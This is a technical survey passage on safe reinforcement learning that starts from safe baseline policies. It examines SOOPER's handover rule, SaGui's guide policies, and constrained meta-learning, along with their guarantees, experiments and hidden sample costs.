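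## Starting from a policy already known to be safe

Most of the algorithms covered so far that stay within budget from the first episode, including SWEET and ActSafe, start from a safe baseline policy. They use it mainly to collect their first data without breaking the constraint. A good baseline can also shorten the search for a reward, but obtaining the baseline takes samples too.

### What a baseline contributes

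An agent with no information can choose a safe first action only by luck. Yang, Simão and colleagues therefore treat some prior knowledge as a requirement for training without violations (*Training and Transferring Safe Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, 2022). In the ten-step corridor, an uninformed agent's first action would already break the budget. This reasoning depends on the budget, however. A slow robot in a nearly empty room might move at random and still cause less harm than its budget allows, so it could start without prior knowledge.

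With a baseline, the agent can try something new and let the baseline take over when the risk gets too high. The baseline must then be safe from the states where it takes over, which is a stronger requirement than being safe from the initial state. A policy that drives a car at 30 km/h may never crash on its own but could easily crash if it took control at 120 km/h on a bend.

A baseline can also lead the agent towards useful states. Suppose the agent in the corridor knows the harmless action in every state. One possible baseline takes that action at once. Another advances through eight states and takes it in the ninth. Neither ever hits a hazard or earns a reward, but they leave the agent with very different searches under a budget of 0.01 hits per episode:

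| Baseline | Episodes with directed search | Episodes with random search |
|---|---|---|
| Stops in the first state | about 500 | about 102,000 |
| Stops in the ninth state | about 100 | about 300 |

The second baseline makes directed search five times faster and random search about 340 times faster. Random search gains more because it has to get every remaining step right in a single episode, and the second baseline leaves only two steps.

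### How SOOPER decides when to hand over

SOOPER, the algorithm in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, uses a baseline both as a fallback and as a guide. The agent follows an exploring policy and keeps a running total of its cost. Before each action, it adds three numbers:

cost so far + predicted cost of taking this action and then following the baseline + a penalty for uncertainty.

If the sum is below the budget d, the agent takes the action. Otherwise, it follows the baseline policy for the rest of the episode. The full rule discounts later costs. As in ActSafe, the penalty grows with the disagreement between several neural networks.

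Suppose d is 25 and the agent has incurred a cost of 13. The model predicts that the baseline would add 8, and the penalty is 5. The sum is 26, which exceeds d, so the baseline takes over. After more episodes the penalty has fallen to 1, so the sum in the same situation is 22 and the agent may continue. The safe set thus expands without the agent having to list the policies in it.

The paper proves the same kind of safety guarantee as ActSafe's, which limits the expected cost of every episode.

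The agent trains its exploring policy inside the learned model, where crashes do no harm. Handing control to the baseline ends the episode, and the agent receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the baseline would have earned from there. If the baseline would earn 5 and the agent can find a safe way to earn 8, it learns to avoid the handover. The training problem then has no constraint, so any ordinary algorithm can solve it, and there is no Lagrange multiplier that could stay too high for too long. SAILR, an algorithm from 2021, also ends episodes when a backup policy steps in, but its designer has to choose the final reward by hand.

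When the researchers removed these endings from the model, the agent kept incurring high costs on a cart-and-pole task and a race-car task, because it had no way to learn that its plans would trigger a handover.

### One objective for reward, exploration and expansion

SOOPER's agent maximises the task reward plus a bonus for visiting states where the model is uncertain. This bonus helps the agent both find reward and enlarge the safe set, whereas ActSafe expands the safe set in a separate phase. According to the SOOPER paper, a separate phase uses samples on a policy unrelated to the task, and the agent may collect arbitrarily little reward during that phase.

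This objection is much weaker when the reward is sparse and the baseline never earns it. Every plan and every handover then has a predicted reward of zero, so only the bonus distinguishes them. The agent would still avoid handovers, because in the model they end the episode and stop it from collecting more bonus. But it would explore much as ActSafe does during expansion. SOOPER should have a clear advantage if the baseline sometimes reaches the target, because the model then contains examples of success.

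The size of the bonus also needs tuning. On the cart-and-pole task, the agent explored too little when the bonus was small, and gave up reward to explore more than it needed to when the bonus was large.

The paper limits the total reward that the agent gives up over N episodes, compared with the best safe policy, to the order of

Γ^(7/2) √N,

where Γ measures how much information about the environment the data could provide. If Γ grows more slowly than N^(1/7), the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero. ActSafe's theorem covers only the final policy, so a bound on the reward lost during learning is a real advance.

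The bound doesn't show how long learning takes, because it hides an enormous constant. The proof has to relate the best policy's actions to the baseline's, so it assumes that the baseline varies its actions at random and could take any action. If a robot has two motor commands between −1 and 1, and the random variation has a standard deviation of 0.5, the constant that compares the two policies is at least 3.5 million. With a standard deviation of 0.2, it exceeds 10⁴². The regret bound grows with the square of this constant.

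The theorem also assumes that the reward changes smoothly from state to state, so it does not strictly cover the usual kind of sparse reward, which jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a target.

### A demanding assumption about the baseline

To prove that the agent approaches the best safe policy, the paper assumes that in *every* state, the baseline's expected future cost is no higher than the best policy's. This is often plausible near the baseline's usual route, since a cautious policy should cause less harm than one that uses up the budget to earn more reward. But the assumption also covers states the baseline never visits on its own, and it can fail there. For example, if a Safety Gym robot is in a hazardous patch, a baseline that only brakes would leave it there, incurring more cost than a better policy that drives out.

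The safety guarantee doesn't depend on this part of the assumption, because the handover rule already counts the safety cost the baseline would incur from each state. But the agent may lose reward. According to the paper, SOOPER then finds only the best policy among those that can safely hand over at any time.

Suppose the best route runs through a narrow gap between two pillars. A skilled policy gets through at a cost of 5, but the clumsy baseline would add a cost of 40 if it took over halfway through. With a budget of 25, the agent can never enter the gap, however accurate its model becomes. If the only reward lies on the other side, the agent will never earn it.

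### Tests in simulation and on a race car

The researchers first trained baseline policies in simulators whose physics differed from the test environment, such as in the length of a pole or the strength of a motor. The agents then continued learning in the test environment. The five tasks were swinging up a pole on a cart, making a two-legged body walk, making a humanoid walk, steering Safety Gym's Point robot to goals, and driving a simulated race car. The other algorithms, SAILR, CRPO and a primal-dual method that adjusts a Lagrange multiplier, all started from the same baseline policies.

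SOOPER stayed within budget throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, it earned at least about as much reward as any other method that stayed within budget. The researchers estimated costs by averaging over 128 episodes. SOOPER also stayed within budget when they added random noise to every action, up to a quarter of the largest possible command.

When the researchers combined the handover rule with CRPO, the agent was still safe but learned more slowly and ended with less reward. The handover rule therefore keeps the agent safe, but much of the learning speed comes from training in a model where handovers end the episode.

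Another test used a baseline learned from 2 million recorded steps on a Safety Gym goal task instead of in a simulator. SOOPER again stayed within budget and outperformed the other methods. The researchers then trained a real remote-controlled race car, acting 60 times a second, to reach a goal behind three tyres. The car started from a baseline trained in a simulator. On average over five runs, it roughly doubled its reward and met the constraint throughout training.

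None of these tasks has a sparse reward. The Point robot and the race car earn reward at every step for getting closer to the goal, plus a bonus for being there. The other three are standard control tasks, whose usual rewards are also dense. The experiments are good evidence that SOOPER can safely improve a mediocre policy, but they do not show that it can find a reward the baseline has never reached.

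#### Fallback or guide?

One experiment separates the baseline's value as a fallback from its value as a guide. The researchers halved the radius of the goal, which shrank its area to a quarter, and kept a baseline trained on the larger goal. They compared four agents over 200 episodes.

| Exploring policy starts from | Fallback | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The baseline | The baseline | Learned fastest |
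| The baseline | Braking | Safe, but learned more slowly |
| Nothing | The baseline | Had not learned the task by the end |
| Nothing | Braking | Had not learned the task by the end |

The agents in the first and third rows had the same fallback and used the same algorithm, so the head start alone explains the difference between them. Even with a dense reward, a good fallback was not enough to make learning fast. (The second agent used SAILR's rule for stepping in, so its slower progress may not be due to braking alone.)

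### A guide trained without a reward

SOOPER's baselines had already been trained on the task or a similar one. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) introduced an earlier method, SaGui, for cases where the task isn't known in advance. A *guide* policy first learns to move around safely in a simulator or laboratory, where violations are acceptable. It receives the cost signal but no task reward. Once the task is known, the guide helps a new policy, the *student*, learn it without violations.

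The guide must stay within a cost limit, and it earns intrinsic rewards for the distance it covers at each step and for acting unpredictably. A guide trained only to act unpredictably was also safe, but it explored a smaller area, and its student needed more interactions to find a good policy. Distance is still a crude measure of exploration, since a robot driving in circles would also earn the reward.

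In the version that worked best, the student acts until it first incurs a cost in an episode, and the guide takes over for the remaining steps. The student also earns a bonus for choosing actions the guide would likely choose. The weight of this bonus is the Lagrange multiplier, so the student imitates the guide more when the student's costs are over budget and less when they are within it.

Unlike SOOPER, SaGui switches to the safe policy only after harm has occurred. This may be good enough if the first collision just scratches the robot and the budget allows several collisions, but not if it destroys the robot.

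The tests used three Safety Gym environments with ten random seeds each. SaGui stayed safe throughout training, and so did EGPO, an algorithm that had the advantage of a policy already trained on the target task. Agents that learned from scratch violated the constraint early on, and in the hardest environment they never became safe.

Copying a pretrained policy and then adjusting it to the task didn't help. The agents lost their initial safety and may even have learned more slowly as a result of starting this way. In the experiment with the smaller goal, by contrast, starting from the baseline was essential. The earlier training task probably explains the difference. A policy that can drive to a large goal already does most of what a small goal requires, whereas a policy trained to cover distance has to unlearn much of its behaviour.

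In *CEM* (2023), Yang and Spaan train a guide to spread its visits evenly over the states it can safely reach, which is closer to real exploration than covering distance. They suggest that a safe guide is especially useful when the reward is sparse. That is plausible, because a student is unlikely to find a distant reward if its guide never leaves the starting area. SaGui's experiments did not test this idea, because the student earned reward for every step towards the goal.

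### Learning from a family of related tasks

*Meta-learning* uses experience from many related tasks to learn a new one faster. Ni and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Constrained Meta Reinforcement Learning with Provable Test-Time Safety*, apply it to a family of tasks that may differ in their rewards, costs or physics. In simulation, their algorithm prepares two things:

- one policy that is safe on every task in the family
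- a list of candidate policies, each close to the best for one representative task, with a prediction of how much reward and cost it will produce.

The agent then faces a real task from the same family without knowing which one it is. It picks the candidate with the highest predicted reward but begins by running the safe policy. It then uses the candidate in a growing share of episodes, as in SWEET's mixtures. If the observed rewards or costs differ too much from the predictions, the agent discards the candidate and tries the next one.

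The safe policy's margin determines how often the agent can use the candidate policy at first. With γ = 0.9, costs of at most 1 per step and a margin of 1, the first mixture uses the candidate in about 5% of episodes. This share rises quickly towards 100% as evidence accumulates.

#### What training cannot remove

Let M be the number of representative tasks needed to cover almost the whole family, and let ζ be the margin that a single policy can keep on all of them. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that learning the real task takes on the order of

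M / ((1 − γ)⁵ ζ² ε²)

steps, with every policy safe along the way. They also prove a matching lower bound. On the hardest families, no algorithm can do better, even if it can query any state of the new task directly.

This is the figure Vaswani and colleagues give for a strict constraint, with M replacing SA, the number of state-action pairs. Training on related tasks can therefore spare the agent from learning about every state and action, but on the hardest families of tasks it still needs all the extra samples that a strict constraint requires, however long it has trained beforehand.

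M is also often large, because two tasks count as alike only if they differ by less than about ζε(1 − γ)³. With γ = 0.99, ζ = 10 and ε = 1, this is 0.00001. Suppose the tasks differ in a single property, such as how often a motor slips, and it is spread evenly over a range of 0.5. Then M is about 25,000. For 100 states and 4 actions, the bound is about 160 times lower than the best one known for safe learning without earlier training, which is on the order of

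S²A / ((1 − γ)⁶ ζ² ε²).

If two such properties vary independently, M rises to about 625 million, and the bound becomes about 160 times higher than without training. An agent would then do better to keep the safe policy and ignore the candidates. Ni and Kamgarpour acknowledge that training offers little benefit when M is large.

The new algorithm was tested on a 7 × 7 grid with a sparse reward, given only at the goal. The tasks differed in how often the agent moved in a random direction. The best route was a short one between hazards when random moves were rare, and a longer one around the edge when they were more frequent. In ten test tasks, every method stayed safe, and the new algorithm lost about half as much reward as the best of the other methods.

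The agent did not have to search for the goal, however. During training, the algorithm had a complete model of each grid and calculated the best route directly. In the new grid, the agent only had to learn which route suited the noise.

### Where the saved samples went

All three methods reduce the number of samples the agent needs after deployment, but they rely on data or knowledge obtained beforehand. Published comparisons usually leave out the effort of obtaining it.

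| Method and test | Preparation | What the comparison counts |
|---|---|---|
| SOOPER, changed physics | Baseline trained in simulators | Learning in the test environment |
| SOOPER, recorded data | 2 million recorded steps | Learning after the recording |
| SaGui | Guide trained in a controlled environment | Learning the target task |
| Ni and Kamgarpour | Complete models of the training tasks | Learning the new task |

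Leaving simulated steps out of the total is reasonable if the question is how long a real machine must practise and how much damage it may do. A million simulated steps may take minutes and cannot break anything. Recorded steps, however, had to be taken by a real machine. At ten steps a second, 2 million steps would take a physical robot about 56 hours. A company that already has the logs needs no extra machine time, but if engineers had to collect them for the purpose, those steps would make up most of the total.

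The origin of the data can also be hard to trace. In a second experiment with the real race car, SOOPER's baseline came from only 25,000 recorded steps, roughly ten minutes of driving. The policy that drove the car during those minutes came from a simulator, so the experiment also depended on simulated training.

Ni and Kamgarpour's formula for the number of samples also leaves out a large amount of preparation. Suppose ten representative tasks cover a family, and the designer wants the guarantees to hold with 95% probability. The training stage then draws a first batch of about 41 million simulated tasks and compares them with one another. That batch is too small to confirm that the ten tasks cover the family, so the algorithm has to double it three times, to about 330 million.

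Yang and colleagues say they don't count the guide's training. They argue that one guide can serve many tasks, so the training it adds per task becomes negligible. This is a good argument for a warehouse robot that gets a new job every week, but not for a machine built to do a single job. If a guide took 2 million steps to train and saved 200,000 steps on each task, it would take ten tasks to save as many steps as its training used.

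Whether a comparison is fair therefore depends on what policies and training the other methods started with. SOOPER's main tests are fair in this respect because all the algorithms started from the same baselines. SaGui's advantage over agents that learned from scratch partly reflects its extra training, so its comparison with pretrained agents is more informative. In the grid experiment, all the methods had the same safe policy, but two of the three competitors had no training on related tasks.

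Combining all steps into one total would also be misleading, since a simulated crash and a real one are not equally bad. Studies would be more useful if they reported simulated steps, recorded real steps and new real steps separately, with the number of violations in each. When rewards are sparse, a study should also state whether the baseline had ever reached the reward, because if it had, the hardest part of the search happened before the count began.

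Exploring in a simulator saves real samples only if what the agent learns there still holds outside it. SaGui's guarantee requires costs to arise in the same way in both settings, and the guarantee for meta-learning requires the real task to come from the family of tasks used in training. SOOPER tolerates a larger difference between the two settings, as long as the baseline is cautious enough. In its simulated race-car test, the baseline learned in a model that ignored how the tyres interact with the ground, and the agent still kept its costs within budget in a model that included this interaction.
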